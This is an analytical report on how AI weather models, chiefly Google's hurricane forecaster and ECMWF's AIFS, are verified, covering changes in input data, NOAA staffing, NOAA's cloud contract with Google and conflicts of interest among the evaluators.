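| Google's three-day track forecast compared with | Gain in the Atlantic | Gain in the eastern Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based model | 23 hours | 38 hours |
| HCCA | 12 hours | 20 hours |
| NHC official forecast | 9 hours | 15 hours |

So the claim holds when the comparison is with a single good physics-based model, but it overstates the gain over the best guidance NHC had. The gain also depends on how far ahead the forecast is. In the Atlantic, the gain over ECMWF's model fell to about 15 hours for four-day forecasts and to less than an hour for five-day forecasts.

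Google's three-day forecasts of Atlantic storm intensity had an error of 14.6 knots. Both of NOAA's current high-resolution hurricane models reached that error between 36 and 48 hours ahead, so Google's model matched their accuracy more than a day further out. The official NHC forecast had the same three-day error as Google's.

Google DeepMind also equates the advance with a decade of progress. For intensity, it bases this claim on the record of HWRF, a NOAA hurricane model that the agency has since replaced. The choice is understandable because a long record requires an older model, but the advance is smaller when measured against HWRF's successors. Their two-day Atlantic intensity error in 2025 was about 15.5 knots, compared with 18.8 knots for HWRF.

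NHC issues hurricane watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds are expected, and warnings about 36 hours before. Unless it changes that practice, more accurate track forecasts are more likely to shrink the stretch of coast under warning than to provide the "extra day of warning" that Google DeepMind describes.

### Hurricane Melissa

Melissa became a tropical storm in the Caribbean on 21 October 2025. The winds steering it were weak, and model forecasts of its track differed widely. On 28 October it struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane with winds of 160 knots, which tied the Atlantic record for a landfall. It killed 93 people across the Caribbean and did $8.8 billion of damage in Jamaica, according to preliminary figures in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, a presentation by Reinhart, a senior forecaster at NHC.

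NHC forecast Melissa unusually well. Five days before landfall, when the storm's winds were only 40 knots, it predicted a Category 4 hurricane over western Jamaica. A day later, its predicted landfall position was off by just 11 nautical miles, though this was partly luck, since its five-day errors for the storm averaged around 100 miles. Almost three days before landfall, it predicted that Melissa would hit as a Category 5, a strength it had never before predicted for a storm that was still Category 1.

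Google DeepMind says its model helped NHC make this forecast by predicting both the rapid strengthening and the landfall in Jamaica. The scores support this claim better for track than for intensity. Reinhart reports that Google's model predicted track about as well as the official forecast or slightly better, and far better than every other individual model. For intensity, NHC's forecasters had smaller errors than any of the models up to 96 hours ahead.

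The model may still have influenced the intensity forecast. Cangialosi and colleagues write in the preview that better regional hurricane models and the new AI ensembles together gave forecasters the confidence to predict stronger storms, and they give Melissa as an example. But nobody can say how much each contributed. NHC could find out only by having forecasters write down a forecast before they looked at Google's, which would be hard to justify with a hurricane approaching Jamaica.

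Melissa also shows how much one storm can change a season's average. The main US global model forecast its northward turn too early, and Local 10 reports that the storm raised that model's Atlantic track errors for the season by roughly 20–30% in forecasts four to seven days ahead.

### The 2026 season

The first 2026 figures come from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief and a co-author of Google's *Nature* paper. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports his preliminary scores up to 6 September. Google's model had smaller track errors than every other publicly available model in his comparison, and its five-day track error was as much as 30% smaller than NHC's. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA's were the most accurate. The comparison left out both of ECMWF's models.

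The 30% lead that Franklin reports, up from 6% in 2025, is weak evidence that Google's model has overtaken NHC at five days in the Atlantic, because his figures pool the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific. The Atlantic produced ten named storms and a single hurricane, which formed a month after Franklin's cut-off, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Most of the long-range forecasts in the pool must therefore come from the Pacific, where Google's model already had a five-day lead of 22% the year before.

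Hurricane Lowell, which reached Category 5 in the Pacific, exposed a weakness in Google's model that average error doesn't measure. In early September the storm passed close to Kauaʻi and Niʻihau, the westernmost main islands of Hawaii, after its track shifted well to the east over three days. Google's model had by far the smallest track errors for the storm, but its successive forecasts swung back and forth while NHC's moved steadily east. Franklin thought NHC had settled on the correct track sooner.

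It may seem odd that a forecast can be more accurate and less helpful. Suppose a storm will pass exactly over a town, and two forecasters each make four forecasts:

| Forecast | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 miles west | 60 miles west |
| 2 | 20 miles east | 45 miles west |
| 3 | 30 miles west | 30 miles west |
| 4 | 10 miles east | 15 miles west |
| Average error | 25 miles | 37.5 miles |
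| Average change between forecasts | 50 miles | 15 miles |

Forecaster A has the smaller average error, but an emergency manager deciding on an evacuation might well prefer B's steadier forecasts. According to Local 10, NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy for steadiness, so part of Google's lead over the official forecast reflects NHC's different aim. NHC publishes a comparison of consistency, in which its forecasts for 2023 to 2025 changed less than those of the main models, but the comparison doesn't include Google's model, which had only one live season in that period.

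The Atlantic's only hurricane, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 storm. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports an analysis by HurriLab, a company founded by Wallace Hogsett, NHC's former science officer and a co-author of the *Nature* paper. The physics-based ensembles from ECMWF and the US predicted a storm that was too weak and too slow, with landfall too far west and at least a day late. Google's ensemble was closest on location, and three days ahead it predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

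HurriLab scored whole ensembles with the fair energy score, which is the CRPS applied to positions on a map, using distances instead of differences between values. The "fair" version removes the advantage of having more members, which matters because Google now offers up to 1,000. Google's models scored best, followed by the machine-learning ensembles from ECMWF and NOAA. The agencies' physics-based ensembles were far behind, though these results cover only one storm.

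The current versions of Google's model performed almost equally well on Isaias. This fits the company's tests in *WeatherNext 3* (2026), where the newest version had only slightly smaller average track and intensity errors than its predecessor. The newest version's ensemble was also more overconfident about a storm's strength and size, meaning that the spread among its forecasts was too small for their accuracy. Google's researchers suggest that the larger model may have fitted the cyclone data too closely. Forecasters who use the spread to judge the chance of an extreme outcome would need to allow for this overconfidence.

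Lowry reports that, in Franklin's preliminary figures as of mid-October, Google's model was still forecasting storm tracks more accurately than NHC across both oceans. NHC published its full scores for 2025 on 30 March 2026, so its full scores for the second season will probably come out in spring 2027.

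## Does a test stay valid when the model or its inputs change?

The scores for Google's hurricane model cover two seasons, and the model's input changed between them. The model starts each forecast from ECMWF's analysis, which comes from the same system as ECMWF's physics-based model. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF upgraded that system to Cycle 50r1. From that day, every machine-learning model that starts from ECMWF's analysis received slightly different input than in its earlier tests, even if nobody had altered the model.

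### ECMWF's trial of the new analysis

According to Polichtchouk, Massart and Kipling (2025), in *Upgrade to IFS Cycle 50r1*, the new version of the IFS has a new ocean and sea-ice model, links the ocean more closely to the atmosphere when it produces the analysis, and better represents the snow on sea ice. ERA5 comes from the older version that ECMWF used in 2016.

At the start of 2026 ECMWF was still running four company models twice a day, all from published weights. Before the upgrade it tested how they would respond, along with its own machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which went into official use in February 2025. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, describe the experiment. ECMWF started each machine-learning model from the old analysis and from a pre-operational version of the new one, for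 every day from 21 January to 20 March 2026. It scored the first set of forecasts against the old analysis and the second set against the new one. For temperature and wind near the ground, it used weather station readings instead. The result for each model was the difference between the two errors:

change = RMSE (old start, old truth) − RMSE (new start, new truth)

A positive number means that the model did better after the change.

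| Model | Fine-tuned on ECMWF's operational analyses? | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF's physics-based model (old and new versions) | Not applicable | Errors fell |
| Pangu-Weather | No | Almost none |
| FourCastNet | No | Almost none |
| GraphCast | Yes | Errors rose, more than for any other model |
| Aurora | Yes | Errors rose |
| AIFS v1.1 | Yes | Errors rose |

The new analysis was more accurate than the old one (ECMWF, 2026), but none of the machine-learning models forecast better overall when they started from it. ECMWF called the effect on AIFS an "unexpected adverse reaction". *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that the first version's errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Even Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, whose accuracy barely changed, became less accurate relative to the physics-based model.

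The scoring leaves some doubt because the reference changed along with the starting data, so a larger error could mean a worse forecast or just a reference that is harder to match. The physics-based model did better under the same scoring, but it has an advantage because the new analysis comes from the same system. Results against weather stations, which are a cleaner reference, were similar but more variable. The trial also covered only two months of one winter, and the main scores were for the northern hemisphere.

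The models' average bias over the northern hemisphere stayed about the same, but this hid a regional problem. GraphCast's six-day forecasts were colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia when it started from the new analysis, and its errors there grew. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suggest that the new treatment of sea ice could be the cause, though they did not test this.

### How fine-tuning ties a model to its input

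A live forecast starts from an operational analysis, which differs in many small ways from the ERA5 data that most models first train on. ECMWF narrowed this gap by fine-tuning AIFS v1.1 on its operational analyses from January 2016 to January 2023. Fine-tuning makes forecasts more accurate, but the model also learns the quirks of the analysis, as the tests on record heat suggested.

Suppose the old analysis typically puts the air over a stretch of winter sea ice at −20°C. The new one adds a layer of insulating snow and gives −25°C in the same weather. In the data used to fine-tune a model on the old analysis, −25°C occurs there only during real outbreaks of Arctic air, which tend to spread south. When that model starts from the new analysis, it may forecast a cold spell over the nearby land that never arrives. A model trained only on ERA5 was never fitted as closely to the operational analysis,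 so it has less accuracy to lose when that analysis changes.

Five models are too few to prove that fine-tuning caused the difference, because the models also differ in age and design. AIFS provides better evidence, because ECMWF recovered the model's accuracy only by fine-tuning it on the new analysis.

A model that copes with one change may still fail under another. *HealDA* (2026), a paper on a machine-learning system that produces analyses, reports tests that started several forecast models from data on a grid of about 100 kilometres, four times coarser than the models' own. In these tests, only Pangu-Weather, which ECMWF's upgrade hardly affected, was sensitive to the coarser data. Its forecasts were unstable for the first 18 hours and poor afterwards, even when the coarse data came from ERA5.

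In *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026), Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues replaced the source of the starting data. They ran GraphCast, Aurora, AIFS and the Chinese model FengWu on 24 dates in 2023, starting from ERA5, from NOAA's analysis and, where available, from HealDA's. Errors were generally larger with the other two sources than with ERA5. They scored every forecast against ERA5, which favours forecasts that start from it, and they don't conclude that ERA5 is the more accurate analysis.

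They also propose a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. It adjusts the starting data until a short forecast from it agrees with real observations, and it removed much of the loss. In these tests the observations came from six hours after the forecast's start, so a service using the method the same way would have to wait for them.

### Retraining AIFS

ECMWF had about five months of data from early versions of the new system, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024. According to *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the AIFS developers first tried a final round of training on the new data alone. The model either fitted this small sample too closely or did not learn enough from it, depending on how strongly each training step adjusted the weights. Mixing the new data with the years of operational analyses worked better, and ECMWF used this method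 for AIFS v2.

Whether AIFS v2 was an improvement depends on what it is compared with. Compared with the old AIFS started from the old analysis, which is what users had before May, v2 was mostly better for the first five days, with sharper maps but slightly worse RMSE. In the Arctic, however, its errors in near-ground temperature were up to 30% larger. When both versions started from the new analysis, v2 was better. The Arctic losses were also less evident when forecasts were checked against observations instead of the analysis.

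ECMWF's own accounts differ in tone. Clare and colleagues describe the remaining Arctic problem as small, while Chantry and colleagues give the 30% figure. Both note the shortage of new data. The sample included only one northern winter month, December 2024.

ECMWF says it launched AIFS v2 on the same day as the upgrade because the old version did worse on the new analysis. It thinks each future upgrade of its physics-based model will very probably require a new AIFS too.

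Outsiders had more trouble repeating the test. On ECMWF's user forum, in the thread *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*, one user wanted to run AIFS v1.1 from both analyses for a northern summer. The user could find the new analysis only from November 2025 onwards and asked for the 2024 data that ECMWF had used in training. ECMWF staff answered other questions in the thread but not this one. AIFS is an open model, so the user could run it, but could not make the comparison without summer data from the new analysis.

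### Why ECMWF stopped running the company models

ECMWF ended its daily runs of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast, Aurora and FourCastNet with the upgrade. The worse scores prompted the discussion, but Ben Bouallègue and colleagues give several other reasons. These first-generation models were increasingly out of date. Aurora and Pangu-Weather did not forecast rain, and Google and Nvidia had replaced GraphCast and FourCastNet with newer models that give probabilities. ECMWF also thought users now had better alternatives from public agencies, such as Germany's AICON, Canada's GEML and NOAA's new AIGFS and AIGEFS, and it gave this more weight than the models' faults.

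ECMWF retrained its own model, AIFS, but left the companies' competing models as they were. It had good reasons, given its limited time. Retraining GraphCast or Aurora would have been extra work on models that their developers had moved on from, and the result would no longer have been the developer's product. But any comparison after May 2026 between AIFS v2 and the original GraphCast, both started from ECMWF's analysis, partly reflects the fact that only AIFS was retrained.

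The decision also removed a public check on company models, since the alternatives all come from public agencies. Anyone can still run the old models, but ECMWF describes its software for doing so as experimental, with limited support and no plans for expansion. A small weather service that runs GraphCast this way would see no error message after 12 May, but its forecasts would probably get a little worse.

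### Google's update and its live comparison

Google faced the same problem. It trained the version of WeatherNext 3 that users receive on data up to 30 June 2026. According to *WeatherNext 3*, Google included the experimental 50r1 data from 20 January to 11 May to give the model as much of the new analysis as possible.

WeatherNext 2 was not trained on any of the new data. The paper gives two end dates for its training data, 2024 in one place and 2025 in another, but both fall before the new data begin. The model page for the released weights, Hugging Face's *WeatherNext 2*, supports 2024. An evaluator who wants to test the model on the weather of 2025 needs to know which date is right.

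Most of the published evidence for WeatherNext 3 comes from a version with different weights from the current model. Google ran its main tests on the weather of 2024, using a version trained only to the end of 2023 and starting every forecast from the old analysis. The training cutoff was the right way to keep the test year out of the training data, but these tests don't measure how the current model performs on the current analysis.

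Google therefore added a live comparison, from 1 July to 11 August 2026, of forecasts from the operational feeds of WeatherNext 3, WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's AIFS ensemble (by then in version 2). The training data ended the day before the test began. WeatherNext 3 beat the AIFS ensemble on every quantity above the ground, by about 10% on average in the first week. It also had lower errors at weather stations that Google had kept out of training.

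Two forecasts a day for six weeks gives only 84 forecasts, many of them for overlapping days. The researchers warn against reading too much into small differences, and their rain results were noisy. For conditions above the ground, they scored the two systems against slightly different reference data, because Google and ECMWF convert the same analysis to the models' grids in different ways. Near the ground, the choice of reference data and grid explained part of WeatherNext 3's lead, though it stayed ahead on most quantities after the researchers allowed for this.

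The test was also limited to the northern summer, so it did not cover the winter Arctic, where AIFS v2 had the most trouble with the new analysis. It did not include tropical cyclones either, and Google's cyclone tests covered only the storms of 2024.

WeatherNext 2 did better than one might expect, given that Google had not fine-tuned it on the new analysis. ECMWF had fine-tuned AIFS on that analysis, yet at the stations the AIFS ensemble only matched WeatherNext 2 on temperature and was slightly worse on wind. The upgrade may do little harm in summer, or WeatherNext 2 may have been good enough to match or beat AIFS despite losing some accuracy. Google could test which explanation is right by running WeatherNext 2 from both analyses over the same weeks, as ECMWF did with its five models.

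### What it takes to test again

A test result applies to one version of a model with one kind of input. When either changes, the old score is a reasonable guess about how the new combination will perform, but someone has to check it. To do that, an agency needs either a copy of the model it can run or a feed of forecasts that continues after the change.

A copy of a model is much more useful than a feed of its forecasts. ECMWF could run each model on the same days from the old and new analyses before the upgrade, so it learned about the problem in time to fix AIFS. With only a feed, an agency has to wait for new weather, and it can't easily tell whether a worse score comes from the new input, a new version of the model or a difficult season. The preliminary hurricane scores that Local 10 published in September 2026 show that Google's model still led on storm tracks after the upgrade, but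 not whether it would have done better with the old analysis.

Google DeepMind's release of weights in August 2026 made a proper test possible for WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext Cyclones. By then, their input no longer matched the analysis Google had fine-tuned them on, which ECMWF had retired in May. Anyone who wants to use them for official forecasts should probably repeat ECMWF's experiment first or fine-tune them on newer data. Google has not released the weights for WeatherNext 3, so agencies have only the forecasts that Google provides on request. Google still runs the WeatherNext 2 feed for existing users, who can at least compare its forecasts with those of WeatherNext 3 for the same weather.

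Archives, by contrast, can become outdated. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues explain that the organisers of WP-MIP will add new forecasts to their collection but will not modify existing ones. This keeps the comparison stable, but all the forecasts are for 2024 and the shared starting data come from the old analysis. A service that chose a model based on WP-MIP would still have to test it on current input.

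Not every upgrade calls for this much work. Chantry and colleagues say that 50r1 changed the biases of ECMWF's system more than upgrades usually do because it introduced new ocean and sea-ice models. ECMWF plans its next version for the second quarter of 2027 and expects it to leave the weather forecasts essentially unchanged. The next scientific upgrade, Cycle 51r1, will probably have to wait for a new supercomputer.

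## Do weather services have the staff, computers and independence to check these models?

ECMWF found the problem with its new analysis before the May 2026 upgrade because it had staff who understood both physics-based and machine-learning models, and a supercomputer that could produce the old and new analyses for the same days. NOAA, whose hurricane centre checks Google's model, lost a large part of its workforce in 2025. In July 2026 it chose Google's cloud business to supply the computers for its operational forecasts.

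### Staff losses at NOAA

On 27 February 2025 NOAA dismissed 586 probationary employees, 108 of them at the National Weather Service, according to a union count published by ABC News. Other staff took buyouts or early retirement. Scientific American reported that nearly 600 people had left the Weather Service within a few months and that NOAA planned to hire about 125.

Totals for the year's staff losses vary because they count different things. *Why the US may be unprepared for a deadly storm season* (Dineen, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people across NOAA lost their jobs or accepted buyouts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NOAA's whole workforce fell by nearly 20%, according to *NOAA Workforce Fell Nearly 20% in 2025 as Strong El Niño Nears* (EconoTimes, 2026). The Weather Service alone lost about 15% of its staff, according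 to *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (CBS News, 2026).

The Weather Service has been hiring again. Washington Examiner's *Democrats question NWS about staffing shortages caused by DOGE firings* reports that it had approval for more than 400 new forecasters, of whom about 190 had started. In the six months to early May 2026, it hired more than 200 meteorologists and hydrologists, and NOAA had recently offered jobs to another 206 people, according to Dance, Jones and Graff (2026), in *Storm Season Is Here and the National Weather Service Is Short-Handed*. But CBS News notes that most of the vacancies are entry-level, and Dineen counts dozens of senior meteorologists among those who left. The agency will probably take years longer to replace their experience than to restore its headcount.

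Michigan Public (2025) reports that NOAA fired about 20 people from its Environmental Modeling Center and its Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, which build its own models. One of them, Andrew Hazelton, had worked on HAFS, the high-resolution hurricane model that helped forecasters predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. The firings left fewer people to maintain HAFS, which is also one of the models NHC compares with Google's.

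The cuts also affected observations. Large parts of the central and western United States were missing the morning balloon launch that WMO standards require, partly because of short staffing and partly because of broken equipment, according to *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites* (Gerard, 2026). In April 2026 five tornadoes touched down near Kansas City on a day when the local office had forecast no chance of any. Several launches in the region had been late or missing that morning. Dineen says this could have contributed, but it is hard to know why a single forecast fails. In the autumn the Weather Service told its offices to return to a launch every 12 hours, the schedule before the cuts, according to CBS Detroit's *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches*. Balloon data matter for verification as well as forecasting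 because they are among the few direct measurements of the air several kilometres up, where many of the benchmark scores apply.

NOAA's research arm, the Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research, faced a bigger threat, because the agency's budget request for fiscal year 2026 proposed to end funding for its weather laboratories and the university institutes that work with them. One of these institutes, CIRA, built the public archive of AI forecasts with a NOAA laboratory, and one of its employees wrote NHC's latest verification report with three other people. Congress kept the office funded in the spending law it passed in January 2026. Democrats won control of both chambers from Republicans in the November elections. Gerard thinks it is too early to say much about the effect, though he notes that Congress was already fairly united on many NOAA issues.

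A Weather Service spokesperson told Dineen that the performance of NOAA's models shows "no evidence of degradation". That may be true, but it doesn't show whether the agency still has enough staff to examine new models built elsewhere. For hurricanes alone, the record is reassuring, since NHC still scored Google's model in full after the 2025 season.

### How much work the checking takes

NHC kept its annual check going partly because the check is small. NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, against a long-term average of about 325. Each forecast covers up to eight lead times, so each model has at most 1,920 predicted positions to compare, which a laptop can do in seconds.

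Settling the best track is the slow part, because someone has to weigh the evidence and decide which wobbles in the storm's path to leave out. Cangialosi and colleagues also score forecasts of a storm's size, for which the best track is less certain, and forecasts of whether a storm will form at all. The AI models added to the workload in 2025, when NHC first used them in real time. Many were still changing, and some did not reliably arrive in time for forecasters to use them.

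Other checks take much more computing and expertise. To measure how company models responded to the new analysis, ECMWF had to run two versions of its whole observation-processing system for two months. It then needed specialists in training such models to repair AIFS. Few services have both the computers and the specialists. ECMWF is better placed than most because many governments fund it, so a cut by one of them would hurt it far less than the 2025 cuts hurt NOAA.

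### What agencies learned by building their own models

ECMWF, the German Weather Service, Canada's weather service and NOAA now all run machine-learning models of their own. ECMWF was already running and evaluating outside models before it created its own, AIFS, and Ben Bouallègue and colleagues write that those models inspired it. NHC produced the best public record of how Google's model performs without building a machine-learning model itself. Both ECMWF and NHC already had decades of practice in verifying forecasts.

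Building a model helps an agency explain a score. DWD's developers know from their own trial version of AICON that a low average error can come from a training choice that also blurs the map. ECMWF knew exactly how it had fine-tuned AIFS, so when three of the five machine-learning models got worse on the new analysis, it could see what the three had in common and test its explanation by retraining one of them. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues warned other organisations that fine-tune models on ECMWF's analysis to expect similar effects. An agency with only the scores could have seen that GraphCast had got worse but would have had to guess why.

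The agencies' models owe a good deal to outside work, though in different proportions:

| Model | What it owes to outside developers | What the agency did itself |
|---|---|---|
| AIFS (ECMWF) | The example of the company models | Training, fine-tuning and the shared software |
| AICON (Germany) | A layout based on Ryan Keisler's, with a network of long and short links similar to GraphCast's | Its own reanalysis as training data, on a 13-kilometre grid |
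| GEML (Canada) | GraphCast's design | Training its own weights |
| AIGFS and AIGEFS (NOAA) | GraphCast's design and Google DeepMind's software | Daily operation from NOAA's own analysis |

AICON is the most independent of these in its training data. Göcke and colleagues trained it on a reanalysis from DWD's own model instead of on ERA5, and DWD's model uses different equations and a different method for combining observations. If AICON and a company's model both predict an unusual storm, their agreement is better evidence than agreement between two models trained on the same data.

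NOAA's AI models depend on Google the most. NOAA describes Google DeepMind as "the framework" for the AIGFS suite. FedScoop's *NWS transition to cloud supercomputing could help fuel AI weather prediction* reports that Richard Bandy, who directs the Weather Service's Meteorological Development Laboratory, said some of its AI work began in the cloud on a DeepMind system before moving to NOAA's own machines. NOAA's staff have probably learned a lot from running and adapting such a model. But a model that shares GraphCast's design may also share its weaknesses, so it is a poor independent check on Google's other models. NOAA can still check those against its physics-based models, which Bandy expects the agency to keep and combine with AI.

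European services can also share the work. ECMWF and several national services develop an open-source toolkit called Anemoi for training and running machine-learning weather models. DWD used it for AICON and added components that other services can now use. A small service that joins still needs staff who understand machine learning, but it doesn't have to write all the code itself.

### What poorer services can test

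ECMWF reserves a quarter of its supercomputing capacity for its member and co-operating states, according to *Why ECMWF needs both supercomputing and cloud services* (Modigliani, Palkovič and colleagues, 2026). Hundreds of outside users already run regional models and do research on machines that their countries could not easily build. A service in the Caribbean or most of Africa has no such entitlement and must work with what is publicly available.

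| Check | What it takes | Can a service without a supercomputer do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Score published storm tracks | Archived forecasts, observed tracks and a spreadsheet | Yes |
| Score temperature at its own stations | Archived forecasts and good station records | Usually |
| Score rain | Many gauges, and staff who can correct each model for local errors | Often not |
| Rerun a past storm from different starting data | A published model, and a large graphics processor for Google's newest open ones | Yes for older models, but slowly |
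| Retrain a model after its input changes | Data from the new system, many processors and specialists | No |

The free tools can be too coarse for forecasters in small countries. Google's WeatherNext 2-mini runs in a free online notebook, and Google DeepMind says that it performs very well for its size. But each of its grid cells is 111 kilometres across and covers about 12,300 square kilometres, which is more than the whole of Jamaica (about 11,000). A Jamaican forecaster could use the model to check where a hurricane is heading, but not to compare rain in the Blue Mountains with rain in Kingston.

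In much of Africa, the shortage of rain gauges is probably a bigger obstacle to checking these models than the shortage of computers. Nath and colleagues had to judge rainfall forecasts against three satellite-based datasets that disagreed, and more computing power would not have helped them decide which was right.

Poorer services are also the least likely to notice when a model gets worse, as GraphCast did with the May 2026 upgrade. A simple monthly comparison of forecasts with readings from their own weather stations would be a cheap safeguard, though even that requires assigned staff.

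### Google as the supplier of NOAA's computers

On 27 July 2026 NOAA and Google announced that Google Cloud would be the primary computing provider for NOAA's Weather and Climate Operational Supercomputing System, which runs the agency's forecast models. The system now consists of twin HPE Cray machines in Virginia and Arizona that can each do 14.5 million billion calculations a second, according to Smith (2026), *NOAA Migrates Weather Supercomputing System to Google Cloud*.

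NOAA first sets up the computing capacity in Google's cloud and then transfers the forecast models one by one. It plans to move its main global model and ensemble through early 2027 and to finish the whole move by December 2027. Neither NOAA's announcement nor Google's gives the price, how long the arrangement lasts or the terms on which NOAA could leave, or mentions that NOAA also evaluates Google's weather models.

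NOAA already relied on a contractor for its supercomputers. General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT) designed, installed and manages the present machines and provides them as a service. GDIT estimates the contract's value at $505 million over eight years, with an option for two more. NOAA is therefore exchanging one private supplier for another, but GDIT supplies computing, so NOAA doesn't have to check hurricane forecasts from it.

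NOAA argues for the change mostly on the grounds of flexibility. Its administrator, Neil Jacobs, said the cloud would bring research into daily use faster by "eliminating traditional bottlenecks of on-premise systems" and give the agency access to the latest chips. NOAA also expects fewer and shorter outages and more capacity on demand in storm season. David Michaud, who runs the Weather Service's central operations, told FedScoop that the old equipment was reaching the end of its term anyway. He said that AI models and physics-based models need very different hardware, and that a fixed machine can't easily shift the balance between them if AI develops quickly. Bandy added that a new system for tornado and flash-flood warnings had stayed in demonstration mode because NOAA had no operational cloud to run it in.

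These are good reasons, and other services have made similar choices. The UK's Met Office moved its forecasting to a supercomputer in Microsoft's cloud after running the old and new systems in parallel for more than a month. NOAA is also trying the new system on a small scale and plans performance tests before it moves everything. But *NOAA wants better forecasts* (Robles, 2026) reported in late October that the agency was still working out how to make the transition.

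ECMWF, by contrast, keeps its supercomputers in its own data centre in Bologna, though it has cloud services for research and collaboration. Michael Hawkins, who heads its supercomputing and cloud systems, argues in the article he co-wrote with Modigliani and others that forecasts need guaranteed computing at fixed times, and that owning the machines keeps a strategic capability under "trusted European governance". ECMWF has an interest in defending its own data centre, but the argument about control can still be judged on its merits.

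Critics of NOAA's reliance on private suppliers have mostly focused on contracts for things other than AI models. Richard Spinrad, who led NOAA until January 2025, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he worried about depending on a private company to fill gaps in radar coverage, since a sole provider might lose its funding. *Experts worry Trump’s National Weather Service cuts will result in a patchwork* (Biesecker and Slodysko, 2025) reports fears that taxpayers will end up paying private companies for accurate forecasts. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) describes a conflict of interest in federal cloud security, where the cloud companies pay the assessors who check their claims.

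In weather, the agency pays the company, so Google has a reason to keep NOAA happy. But NOAA could also become dependent on Google. Its planned move to Google's cloud takes about 17 months from the announcement, so it would struggle to leave quickly if the two had a dispute over an evaluation. That gives NOAA's managers a reason to avoid a public quarrel with Google, even if Google never asks for anything.

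The contract probably has little effect on NHC's scoring, which needs almost no computing and uses simple statistical baselines. It could have more effect on comparisons between Google's hurricane model and NOAA's models, which will run mostly on Google's machines from 2027. If output from NOAA's models arrived late, or the models had to run at lower resolution, Google's model would look better even if nobody altered the scores. NOAA could guard against this by publishing when each model run arrives and what computing it had. Forecasters could also still compare Google's model with ECMWF's forecasts, which don't depend on Google's cloud.

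Google has already used the hurricane record to promote the deal. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Modernizing the skies* that NOAA used Google's model to predict Hurricane Melissa's Category 5 landfall five days in advance, but NHC first forecast a Category 5 landfall just under three days ahead. Anyone can correct the exaggeration because NHC's forecasts are public.

### Evaluators who are also co-authors

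Two of the four people who wrote NHC's verification report for 2025, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, also co-wrote Google's *Nature* paper on its hurricane model, which the report scored. The paper's 32 co-authors also include James Franklin, a retired NHC branch chief. Local 10 has published his running scores for 2026.

Kate Musgrave, whose team at Colorado State University evaluated the model before the 2025 season, also co-wrote Google's paper, as did Wallace Hogsett, whose company compared the ensembles for Hurricane Isaias. Every outside evaluation that has shaped the model's reputation as a hurricane forecaster therefore involved at least one person who co-wrote the paper.

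Part of the explanation is that very few people know how to verify hurricane forecasts. Google needed some of them to explain what forecasters want, and the press needed some of them to interpret the results. The job cuts may have made the shortage worse. Spinrad told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many of the most capable meteorologists the government dismissed now work for private companies. He welcomed that, but it leaves agencies with fewer disinterested experts to choose from.

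Co-authors have a stake in a model's success, since a later finding that it performs poorly would embarrass them. They may also have come to think about the problem as its developers do. There is no evidence that either affected a score. NHC's staff also have an opposite interest, because the report compares Google's model with their own official forecasts. They chose to describe Google's lead as slight, although its track errors at two and three days were well below NHC's. They also reported that NHC predicted rapid intensification better than the model did. If the collaboration had biased them towards Google, we might expect to see it in these places.

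The strongest safeguard is that NHC's method is much older than Google's model. The baseline for track skill descends from a 1972 statistical model, and NHC fitted the current Atlantic version to storms from 1931 to 2004, so nobody could have designed it with Google in mind. The report also has two authors, Brad Reinhart and Philippe Papin, who are not on Google's author list.

Outsiders can also recompute the scores. Cangialosi and colleagues took their forecasts and best tracks from NHC's public storm database on 11 February 2026 and published the average errors in tables. Google also publishes its past cyclone forecasts. If a forecast put a storm at 18.0°N, 77.5°W and the best track puts it at 18.4°N, 78.0°W, the storm was further north and west than forecast. A degree of latitude is 60 nautical miles and a degree of longitude there is about 57, so the storm was 24 miles further north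 and 28.5 miles further west. The track error is √(24² + 28.5²), or about 37 miles. A student who repeats this for every forecast and averages the results should get NHC's numbers.

Recomputing the scores would expose an arithmetic mistake or a convenient omission, but the scores would still depend on NHC's judgement. Its staff settle the best track after the storm, when they have already seen the forecasts, and the track also determines which hours count. A different reading of a few poorly defined storms would move the scores of all the models, usually in much the same way. To rule out a systematic effect, someone without ties to Google or NHC could redraw a sample of the tracks from the satellite and aircraft data, without looking at the forecasts. That would be a modest project for a university.

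### ECMWF as judge and competitor

ECMWF has a more obvious conflict of interest, because its own AI model, AIFS, now competes with the company models it tests. When its scientists tested Huawei's Pangu-Weather in 2023, they compared it with their own physics-based model and still gave it a largely favourable verdict. By the time they tested the company models on the new analysis in early 2026, AIFS had been in official use for about a year.

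There is little sign of favouritism in that test. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues reported in the same charts that AIFS, like GraphCast and Aurora, got worse on the new analysis. They credited the company models with building trust in machine learning, and they had reasonable grounds for no longer running those models.

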